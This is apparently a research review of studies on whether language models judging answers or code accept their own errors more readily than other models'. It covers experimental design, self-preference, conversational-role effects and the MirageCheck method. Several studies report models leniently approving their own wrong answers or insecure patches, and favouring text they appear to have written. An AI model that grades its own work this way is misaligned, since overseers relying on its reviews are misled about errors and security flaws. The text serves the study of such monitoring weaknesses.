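A matrix built from few wrong answers is also noisy. With 100 wrong answers from each of two models and rates near 50%, each entry has a standard error of five points and the contrast has one of up to ten, so a contrast of +20 could be only about two standard errors from zero. Strong models get few questions wrong, so researchers need many questions to collect enough errors.

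### Designs that hide or fake the effect

Many studies don't use a matrix. The easiest way to compare verifiers is to give them all the same off-policy pool. With such a pool, no verifier is tested on its own errors, so the experiment can't detect an own-error effect of any size, and verifiers may look better than they would when checking themselves. If one of the tested models produced the pool, only that model is tested on its own errors, so an own-error effect would make it look more lenient than the others.

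*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a fixed pool can mislead developers. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated patches for correctness. AUROC, which measures how often a patch that passed the tests was rated higher than one that failed, was 0.99 on a fixed, off-policy pool but 0.89 when a model wrote a patch and rated it in the same response.

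This isn't evidence of an own-error effect, though. When a model rated its own patches in a fresh context, the score was also 0.99, so the drop seems to come from the conversation, not from the errors. According to the caption of the plotted ratings, GPT-5 gave the on-policy ratings and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the off-policy ones, so the two scores differ in the verifier as well as the setting.

Testing a model only on its own errors (an on-policy pool) can make the effect appear where there is none. If a study finds only that A accepts 60% of its own errors, that result is consistent with the matrix above where the contrast was −10. The same design can also hide the effect in a strict model, since accepting 20% of its own errors looks harmless unless we know that the model accepts only 5% of other models' errors.

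#### Comparing with the wrong generators

Comparing a strong model's own errors with a smaller model's can make the strong model seem blind to its own errors when it isn't, because weak models' errors are easier for any verifier to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators, attributes this to surface-level errors, such as solutions that contradict themselves. If a weak model is the verifier and a strong model's errors are the comparison, the bias is reversed and can hide a real effect. Choosing two equally accurate generators helps, but their errors may not be equally deceptive, so the other model still has to judge both sets.

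Averaging over many generators can bring back the same bias. Lu and colleagues average each verifier's cross-family rate over all the models in other lines, while its self-verification rate comes from a single generator. Suppose a strong verifier with no own-error effect accepts 50% of the errors of any strong model, including itself, and 20% of the errors of any weak one. If the other lines contain two strong models and four weak ones, its cross-family rate is 30%, and it seems to have an own-error effect of 20 points. The bias has the opposite sign for a weak verifier, so much of it cancels in an average over all verifiers. But it remains in a comparison of only the strongest models, which are often the ones people care about.

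Human errors are not a neutral comparison either. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an OpenAI code reviewer that uses the same underlying model as the company's code generator, Codex. They gave the reviewer code with known problems and varied how much computation it could use. It found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced the computation.

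We would expect this if the reviewer had trouble with its own errors, but Codex's bugs might be harder for any reviewer to find. Checking the same code with another company's model would have helped to separate these explanations. The test also includes only problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. It therefore leaves out any kind of bug that both generations of reviewer miss, so it could understate the effect. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get past its own checks. Instead, they track how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes, which was 46% of the time on code written entirely by Codex and 53% on human code.

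Other evidence suggests that human bugs can be harder to catch. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that automated tests built mainly from models' code often missed bugs in human-written programs. Models' errors clustered together, while people's were more varied. Test suites differ from models that judge code, but if model verifiers also tend to miss human bugs, comparing how well a model catches its own errors and people's could hide blindness to its own errors rather than create a false appearance of it.

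#### Choosing the questions

Different models get different questions wrong, so in a matrix each generator's errors come from a different set of questions. One way to make the sets the same is to keep only the questions that every model gets wrong, but this removes most of the cases where a second model could have helped.

The two hypothetical models that check answers by re-solving the question illustrate how much this matters. Half of each model's hard questions are also hard for the other. Each model accepts 38% of its own errors and 19% of the other's, so the contrast is +38 points. If we keep only questions that both got wrong, each accepts 44% of its own errors and 41% of the other's, and the contrast falls to less than 6 points. Nearly all the remaining questions are hard for both models, and we assumed that both are prone to the same mistake on those questions. Questions that every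 model misses are also the most likely to have a faulty answer key, as Bradley found. It's better to keep all the questions and adjust for their difficulty in the regression.

Using only questions that one model got wrong can cause a milder version of this problem. Khullar and colleagues kept only coding tasks that a weaker model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, had failed. That model was not among the ten they tested. If it had been, it would have judged other models' errors only on tasks it couldn't do itself, which would probably have made its own-error effect look smaller.

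#### Showing answers or reasoning

Suppose A and B both wrongly answer $18 in the gift bag problem. Identical answers like these are common with multiple-choice questions. If the verifier sees only the final answer, it gets the same text in both cases, so these errors add nothing to the contrast. That is right for the answers themselves, but A may have counted the no-shows twice while B made an arithmetic slip. If A tends to accept arguments that count the no-shows twice, the experiment won't reveal it.

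Showing the verifier the full reasoning tests whether it finds flawed arguments convincing, but also exposes it to each model's style. Self-preference can then look like blindness to one's own errors, so the comparison on correct answers becomes more important. Ideally, researchers would run the matrix both with and without the reasoning. An effect that appears only with the reasoning could come from convincing but flawed arguments or from familiar phrasing, and the results on correct answers help to tell these apart.

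### Planted errors

Researchers often plant errors so that they know exactly what the verifier should find. But no model made these errors naturally, so the verifier is never checking its own mistakes, even if it wrote the text around them, as in Song's experiment. This design hides any blindness specific to a model's own errors, and detection rates can be too high or too low, depending on how subtle the planted errors are.

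In an early experiment at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared deliberately inserted bugs with naturally occurring ones in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code. For most of its training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers also tested with ChatGPT answers in which a human rater had already pointed out a clear bug.

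The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. When contractors compared critiques of the same code, they preferred CriticGPT's to a human's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones. CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was also smaller on natural bugs, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation. Still, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds. The researchers suspect this is because raters agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to refer to.

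The natural bugs were also a biased sample, because a person had already noticed each one. Another experiment used a test suite to identify errors instead. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems, paired one that passed the tests with one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the correct one. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. This suggests that the critic was weaker on errors that hadn't been selected for being noticeable, although these problems were also harder. ChatGPT and CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint, but the study had no other generator or critic family for comparison, so we can't tell whether the critics had particular trouble with their own family's errors.

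Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, ran a more controlled version of the comparison. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families) on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudokus. In a fifth of the solutions, they planted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. They then cut off a solution right after an error and checked whether the model flagged it.

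The Qwen model flagged 94% of planted errors in Sudoku, but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The Qwen model did better on multiplication, flagging 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared to 99% of planted ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake.

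The models had trained on the right sorts of mistake, at least in multiplication, so unrealistic planted errors don't seem to explain the result there. Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 planted errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and found an exact copy of the model's own error in 95% to 99% of cases. They suggest that the context of an error matters instead. A planted error appears at a random step, often one that the model would have got right, so the model can catch it by redoing the step. A natural error appears where the model tends to go wrong, so redoing the step may well produce the same error.

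This experiment doesn't establish that models are blind to their own errors in particular. The natural errors came from a twin of each model, trained only on correct solutions, and Wu and colleagues didn't report how well each model flagged errors from the other two models' twins. If the Qwen model had as much trouble flagging the Llama twin's errors as its own twin's, the difficulty would apply to natural errors in general. The models were also tiny, and they were continuing a solution rather than checking one in a fresh context.

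A model that plants an error on purpose presumably knows it is an error, so planted errors are the kind it is least likely to be blind to. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of buggy programs, had GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b each add one bug to programs that already contained human ones. It used planted bugs because models' natural bugs are hard to collect at scale, since records of who wrote which code are scarce. Wu and colleagues also tried prompting models to insert errors, and found that the models often admitted the mistake in the text or made implausible ones.

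### Reading a study of this kind

- Does each verifier judge its own errors and other models' errors, and do the other models judge the same sets?
- If the study blames a particular model, are there at least three models, and is any of them a close relative of another?
- Did the models make the errors naturally? If so, did a reference answer identify them, or did someone have to notice them first?
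- Do the averages for self-verification and cross-family verification cover equally strong generators?
- Did the researchers drop any questions because of which models got them wrong?
- Did the verifier see the reasoning or only the answer, and was it in a fresh context?
- Do the researchers repeat the comparison on correct answers?
- How many wrong answers did each model contribute, and are acceptance rates so high or low that odds would be a better measure than percentage points?

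## Do models accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers?

Jin and colleagues had six small models judge their own and each other's wrong answers about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the other models'. The evidence on larger models comes mostly from mathematics, where the comparisons are looser and the results more mixed.

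### Six small models and medical images

The six are vision-language models, which take an image and text together. Three are general-purpose (Qwen3-VL-8B from Alibaba, Gemma-4-E4B from Google and Phi-4-Multimodal from Microsoft) and three specialise in medicine (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). Each model was first told to answer questions from five medical collections concisely. Each then acted as a verifier, which meant it was given an image, a question and a proposed answer and had to judge the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt didn't name the answer's author, and because the answers were short and came without reasoning, they contained few clues to which model had written them.

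The third column of this table gives each verifier's odds ratio for accepting its own errors, from a regression that adjusts for leniency and for how convincing each generator's errors are. The last two columns give the extra acceptance in percentage points, from a smaller experiment that also included correct answers.

| Verifier | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own correct answers |
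|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

Suppose a model would accept another model's wrong answer to some question 50% of the time. Lingshu, which has the smallest odds ratio, would then accept its own wrong answer to that question 70% of the time, and MedGemma, which has the largest, 90% of the time. If the starting rate is 80% instead, these rates become 90% for Lingshu and 97% for MedGemma.

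Chance can't explain these results. The 95% confidence interval for Lingshu runs from 2.06 to 2.62, and the intervals for the other models also lie well above 1. Gemma and MedGemma come from the same model line, so they may miss some of the same errors. That would make the effect look smaller, because the regression counts Gemma's errors as another model's errors when MedGemma checks them, and vice versa.

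The odds ratios exaggerate the average effect of authorship. The regression has a separate term for each pairing of question and verifier, so each ratio applies within a single question. If a verifier accepts almost any answer to one question and almost none to another, even an odds ratio of 8.53 barely changes either rate. In the smaller experiment, MedGemma accepted its own wrong answers only 13 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and the average gap across the six verifiers was 17.6 points.

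That gap is large, but general leniency accounts for more of the accepted errors. The six models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average, and they would still have accepted about half if they had treated them like other models' errors.

### Is it only self-preference?

To test for self-preference, Jin and colleagues used the smaller experiment, which had about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each model. The verifiers also accepted their own correct answers more often than other models' correct answers, by 10.5 points on average. The gap for wrong answers was 7.09 points larger (95% confidence interval 2.21 to 11.97), so a self-preference that is equally strong for right and wrong answers doesn't fully explain the result.

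The gap varies widely between models. Gemma-4 has the largest, at 26 points, and without it the average over the other five falls to 3.3 points. For Phi-4 and MedGemma the gap has the opposite sign: they favoured their own correct answers slightly more than their own wrong ones. MedGemma had the largest odds ratio in the main experiment, but its extra acceptance of its own errors might only reflect a general tendency to favour its own answers.

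The result also depends on whether the comparison uses percentage points or odds. Verifiers accept most correct answers, so a comparison in points can make the advantage on wrong answers look bigger than it is. When Jin and colleagues also compared odds, only Gemma-4 and Lingshu favoured their own errors more than their own correct answers. The other four showed a gap close to zero or in the opposite direction, and HuatuoGPT's 10-point gap disappeared. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for the six tests, though Gemma-4 came closest (p = 0.09).

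However, subtracting the advantage on correct answers may also remove some of the own-error effect. In the earlier example, two models that re-solved the problems each accepted more of their own correct answers than of the other's, even though neither preferred its own style. Some of the 10.5 points could have arisen in the same way.

It is well established that these six models accept their own wrong answers unusually often, but less certain how much of this is specific to errors. Only Gemma-4's results give fairly strong evidence of an error-specific effect on their own. Jin and colleagues say their results don't identify the cause, which could be shared blind spots, answer style or something else particular to each model.

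The results may not carry over to other subjects. Jin and colleagues also compared how five models verified their own answers on medical and general images, and false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on the medical ones.

### Solving the question again

Hiding a model's wrong answer rarely helped it find the correct one, which suggests that seeing the answer wasn't the main thing that misled the verifier. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same model answer each question again without seeing its first attempt. Only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were correct. In 1,138 cases (75.7%) the model made the same error or one compatible with it, and in the other 240 it gave a different wrong answer or one that the researchers couldn't classify.

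The paper also reports a repeat rate of 79.0%, which counts every new answer that matched the original error in meaning. The 75.7% rate excludes new answers that a fresh check against the reference scored as correct. There are also two correction rates, because the fresh check found that five of the 1,503 original answers were correct. Without those five, the correction rate is 8.0%.

On questions with only two possible answers, the models' second attempts were right 13.9% of the time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. On open questions, they were right 7.3% of the time. Most of these errors are therefore ones that a model repeats every time. This may be partly due to the settings, because in at least one of the re-solving tests the model always gave its most probable answer. A little randomness might have produced a few more corrections.

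Re-solving the problem was a worse way to verify an answer than asking the model whether the answer was correct. When re-solving, models accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% when asked directly. This suggests that reading the candidate answer helps these models a little, perhaps because some wrong answers look wrong when the models read them.

The ordinary verdicts don't depend much on the image either. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one they found in the same dataset, the models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct answers they had accepted before. A similar image may show the same finding, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the images.

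In a second test, models judged proposed answers to questions about whether a marked box lay to the left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. They gave a correct verdict 48% of the time with no help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settles the question, and 44% when it included the other, irrelevant coordinate. (Replies without a usable verdict count as failures.) Models that still fail more than 40% of the time when the prompt nearly gives the answer are weak verifiers in general, and stronger models may not share their problems.

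### Feeding the verdict back

In the five-turn loop, where each model revised its answers using its own verdicts, average accuracy fell slightly. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

In a separate run on two of the datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17 points for Qwen3-VL. The wording of the feedback may be partly responsible. The template includes the verdict on the model's previous answer and a request to reconsider and provide "a corrected answer", so a model could apparently be told that its answer was right and still be asked to correct it. The self-correction experiments of 2023 had a similar problem.

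The loop also doesn't test whether models accept their own errors more often than other models' errors, because no model received another model's verdicts. Any lenient verifier would have approved many of the same errors, even if it hadn't made them.

### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues then tried to repair self-verification without a second model. Their method, MirageCheck, re-examines only answers that the verifier has already accepted, such as a model's claim that the fluid in a chest X-ray is on the left.

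1. The same model answers the question again in a fresh context, without seeing the first answer. Say it now answers "right".
2. A step called Contrast takes the two answers, without the image, and turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "On which side is the fluid?"
3. In Measure, the model sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
4. In Bind, it reads the written observation next to the two answers, in random order and without knowing which came first, and picks the one that the observation supports.

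The original acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer. The second answer is used to show what needs checking and doesn't count as a vote.

MirageCheck cut the average false acceptance rate across the five datasets from 73% to 40%. It raised average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, from 55.5% to 61.2%. A verifier that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%. The results broken down by model show smaller gains, from 71% to 45% for false acceptance and from 55.2% to 59.8% for balanced accuracy. The two sets of averages should match because they cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset, so the size of the gain is uncertain by several points.

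Some of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both correct and incorrect. On PMC-VQA, where the gain was one of the larger ones, the false rejection rate rose from 15% to 31%. To test whether stricter verdicts explained the whole effect, Jin and colleagues withdrew the same number of acceptances at random, which lowered balanced accuracy by a point. Withdrawing every acceptance where a single fresh answer disagreed with the candidate raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 58.2%, while MirageCheck reached 64.2%.

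On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, the false acceptance rate fell from 76% to 42%, but balanced accuracy did not improve (52.0% before, 51.75% after). These figures imply that false rejections rose from about 20% to 54%, so the model became stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

MirageCheck also needs many calls to the model, about nine per answer. To check whether the extra calls alone explained its gains, Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts and with nine fresh solutions on the same two datasets. MirageCheck accepted 56% of wrong answers, the vote 76%, and the nine fresh solutions over 99%. Fewer than half of the cases got a usable verdict from all three methods, so the exact gaps may not hold for the rest.

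In the five-turn loop, MirageCheck kept accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.3%. It stopped the models from making their answers worse but rarely led them to better ones. For MedGemma, the share of wrong answers approved at least once rose on three of the five datasets.

### GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on olympiad proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied much stronger models, though all are now more than a year old. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write proofs in numbered steps for 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. After dropping badly formatted proofs, they had 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Human experts marked each step right or wrong, and the three models then marked the same steps.

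Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a larger share of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in the other two models' proofs. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's mistakes seem to be harder for both models to catch. Pandit and colleagues don't calculate the contrast that would show whether Gemini also has particular trouble with its own mistakes.

GPT-5 showed no sign of being worse at catching its own errors, since it caught them more reliably than it caught Gemini's. We can learn little from Claude Sonnet 4's results on its own errors, because it was a lenient verifier overall, accepting 97.5% of all correct steps and 56% of all wrong ones, and because all three verifiers found its errors the easiest to catch.

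Gemini also favoured its own steps when they were correct, accepting 93% of them but only 85% of GPT-5's correct steps. As with the medical models, the cause could be a bias toward its own style or just agreement with its own reasoning.

The marking scheme may exaggerate differences between verifiers. Any step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, even if the step itself is sound. A verifier that overlooks one early mistake may therefore accept a run of steps marked wrong, and the 1,860 steps provide much less evidence than 1,860 independent steps would.

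Pandit and colleagues also found that models usually judged the steps in their own proofs correctly more often than they got the steps right. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But a verifier that accepted every step would be right as often as the generator was, and a verifier can beat that rate just by rejecting more wrong steps than correct ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether models are good at checking their own work.

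### Finding the errors in long reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three models that write out long reasoning before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. GPT-4 divided 1,236 pieces of such reasoning into sections, and human annotators marked the sections that contained errors. Models then had to list the faulty sections.

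All three models did worse on their own reasoning than on the others', and DeepSeek-R1's F1 score was 36% lower. F1 combines the share of faulty sections that the model found with the share of its complaints that were justified, so it can fall because the model missed errors, complained about sound sections, or both. Even the best critic overall, a version of GPT-4, scored only 41 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.

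He and colleagues didn't account for how hard each model's errors are to find, and their analysis suggests this matters. Calculation slips made up only 3% of DeepSeek-R1's errors but 18% of QwQ's, and most of the critics found them easier to spot than any other common type of error. DeepSeek-R1's most frequent errors were in its reasoning. It therefore faces a harder set of mistakes when it checks its own work than when it checks QwQ's, and could do worse without being blind to its own errors in particular. This can't fully explain the results for QwQ, which also did worse on its own reasoning even though many of its errors were easy to spot.

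*CriticBench* (2024), a benchmark with older models and five kinds of task, found that weaker models were sometimes better at judging a stronger model's answers than the stronger model was. The difficulty of the errors can't explain this result, because the verifiers were compared on the same model's answers. We would expect it from an own-error effect, but it would also happen if the stronger model were more lenient in general.

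### Four models grading each other's proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gives enough figures for a rough adjustment. It contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs for competition problems. Graders with experience of olympiad-level mathematics marked each proof correct or incorrect, and when two graders marked the same proof, they agreed 90% of the time. Four of the models also judged each other's proofs and their own. The table gives the percentage of their verdicts that agreed with the human grades.

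| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | o4-mini's proofs | o3's proofs | Qwen3-235B's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 87.1 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| o4-mini | 86.9 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 84.1 |
| o3 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0 | 81.9 | 79.1 | 84.4 |

Gemini and the two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were least accurate on their own proofs. Qwen3 was most accurate on its own.

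As with false acceptance rates, we can assume that each accuracy score is the sum of a baseline, the judge's skill and how easy the prover's proofs are to judge. We can then use the 12 scores where a model judges another model's proofs to predict the four where a model judges its own. On its own proofs, o3 was about 10 points less accurate than predicted, Gemini about 8 points less and o4-mini about 4 points less, while Qwen3 was about 6 points more accurate. How hard the proofs are to judge therefore doesn't explain the weakness of o3, Gemini and o4-mini on their own proofs.

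These figures are rough. If the comparison used the paper's test set of 292 proofs, as the scores suggest, each entry is based on fewer than 75 proofs and has a standard error of four or five points. The gaps for o4-mini and Qwen3 could easily be noise. Gemini's accuracy on its own proofs also did not differ significantly from its accuracy on Qwen3's.

The table also counts two kinds of mistake together. A judge can lose accuracy on its own proofs by accepting wrong ones or by rejecting correct ones, and only the first is a failure to catch its own errors. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. This is plausible, but these accuracies alone don't establish it. A matrix restricted to the wrong proofs would settle the question.

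The human grades aren't fully independent of the models either. After the first few hundred proofs, graders saw a list of possible problems from o4-mini. If o4-mini overlooked an error, a grader relying on the list might have overlooked it too, which would make o4-mini look like a better judge than it is. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether o4-mini agreed with the graders more often once they had the lists, and found no significant difference.

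A model that has trouble finding its own errors can still be useful as a judge of its own work. In another experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then chose one. Choosing by marking each proof correct or incorrect, or by scoring it from 0 to 7, raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%. Comparing the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. The graders didn't see o4-mini's lists of problems in this experiment, so those lists couldn't have influenced the grades. The pairwise method may work better because it doesn't depend on how lenient the judge is. Even if o4-mini would accept two of its own proofs, it may still be able to tell which is better.

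## Does a model go easy on its errors because it thinks it wrote them?

The explanation so far is that a verifier misses its own errors because it has the same gap in knowledge or reasoning as the generator. A rival explanation is that the verifier knows enough to catch the mistake but judges the text more leniently because the text appears to be its own. People do something similar when they stand by a bad decision because they made it. If this were the only cause, hiding who wrote the answer would be enough to solve the problem.

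To separate the two explanations, researchers keep the wrong text fixed and change only who seems to have written it. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In the gift bag problem, an experimenter could paste the $18 solution into the user's message, or insert it into the model's turn as if the model had just written it. The model has the same knowledge either way, so any difference in its response must come from where the text appears.

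### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025) ran this experiment in *Self-Correction Bench* on 14 open-weight models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. The tests used 286 trivial errors (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 school maths solutions with a mistake planted by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions to harder maths problems with a mistake that a language model had made naturally. When the error was in the user's message, the model replied to it. When the error was in the model's own turn, the model continued from the end of the text and could either correct the mistake or stop. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models reached the right answer.

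| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Planted, school maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Natural, harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui measures the gap as a "blind spot", which is one minus the ratio of the success rate in the model's turn to the success rate in the user's message. The averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 18/88, or about 79%, for the planted errors. Across all models and sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

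So these models often fail to correct errors they can correct, but the results don't fit the idea that they go easy on their own errors. "Wait" appeared in the model's own turn, so the error still looked like the model's, and the models usually corrected it anyway.

Tsui instead blames the training data, because ordinary chat assistants learn from polished answers. In five collections of these answers, the typical example contained none of the words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". A model trained on them therefore gets hardly any examples of making a mistake and then correcting it. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Models already trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none.

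The marker that shows whose turn it is has some effect of its own. Tsui calculated the average difference in a model's internal activations between errors in its own turn and errors in the user's message, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. On the school maths problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

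The experiment can't separate authorship from position in the conversation, because a model continues text in its own turn but replies to text in the user's message. Tsui therefore makes claims only about conversational role. The size of the gap also varies a lot between models. With trivial errors in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 98% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, succeeded 0.4% of the time. Since every item contains an error, we also can't tell how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as GPT-3.5 often did when Huang and colleagues asked it to look for problems.

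### Errors the models really made

The model being tested had made almost none of these errors itself. Tsui also took errors that three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) had made on maths and factual questions, and put each one in a user message to the model that had made it. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to fix. But it also means roughly nine in ten errors went uncorrected when nothing in the conversation marked them as the model's own. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fixed 90% of planted school maths errors in a user's message and 58% of the other model's natural errors, but only 6% of its own natural maths errors.

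We would expect this pattern if the model had the same gap both times, but the comparison isn't fair. The model's own errors all come from questions it had already got wrong, many of them competition problems. Without the two hardest sources, the 6% rises to 12.5%, based on 64 errors. The test also counts a model as failing if it says the answer is wrong but can't find the right one, so the models may have rejected more of their errors than these figures show.

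### Ratings that soften later in a conversation

In other experiments, researchers ask the model for a judgment instead of waiting to see whether it corrects itself. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. In some conditions they also gave it advice from an invented second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had hidden it. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see.

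Here the apparent author seems to matter. When Kumaran and colleagues presented the visible answer as another model's, seeing it made almost no difference (the two rates were 31.3% and 33.2%). But the model didn't always stick with a visible answer. In an easier task, picking the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. An earlier answer may have the most influence when the model doesn't know the right one.

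Khullar and colleagues found similar leniency when models reviewed code. Models rated a patch as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own earlier turn, or in the same response as the rating, than when it appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, which made the two harder to distinguish. AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and slightly further when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. In one setting, this leniency made a reviewer five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Letting the reviewer reason more first didn't reliably help.

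Explicitly telling a model that it or another model had written an insecure patch changed its average rating only slightly, typically by less than half a point out of ten.

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's patches, both in a fresh context and with the patch placed in the reviewer's earlier turn. The gap between the two ratings was largest when the reviewer had written the patch, and it often vanished when another model had. A test that uses a fixed pool of patches written by other models can therefore miss the problem, even if it places them in the reviewer's own turn.

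*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the real author might matter. It reports that models can distinguish what they intended to write from text that someone inserted into their turn, by comparing the text with internal activations that reflect their earlier intentions. A model might therefore treat another model's patch as foreign even when the markers label it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and this comparison wouldn't help a model recognise its work in a fresh context, where it has no earlier intentions to draw on.

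This may be compatible with Tsui's results, where inserted errors did produce a large gap. A model that rarely interrupts itself will leave any error in its own turn uncorrected, whoever made it, but it may still rate that text fairly when a user asks for a rating.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

A verifier in a fresh context no longer sees the conversation, but it might still recognise the text as its own and go easy on it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model recognise and prefer their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were over 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it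 preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own. On the other set, the labels made no clear difference. Unlike in the code reviews, the stated author affected these older models' choices at least sometimes.

Later work found that how well models recognize their own writing depends heavily on the test. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and code. Models did better when they compared two texts side by side than when they judged one text alone, where most results were close to chance. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked to name which of ten models wrote a text also scored close to chance.

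Much of models' apparent ability to recognize their own writing comes from judging quality. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to say they wrote whichever text they consider better. They were almost always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than guessing when it came from a stronger one. Most models still beat chance when the researchers' statistical fit put the two models that wrote the texts at equal strength, so quality doesn't explain everything.

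This makes it hard to tell whether models accept errors because they think they wrote them. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong solution because it shares the weakness that led the generator to the error. The solution would look like good work to the verifier, which would then be more likely to claim to have written it. An experiment could therefore find that models claim the same errors they accept, even if recognizing their own work played no part in the acceptance. St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for whether the texts were correct, so their results can't rule this out.

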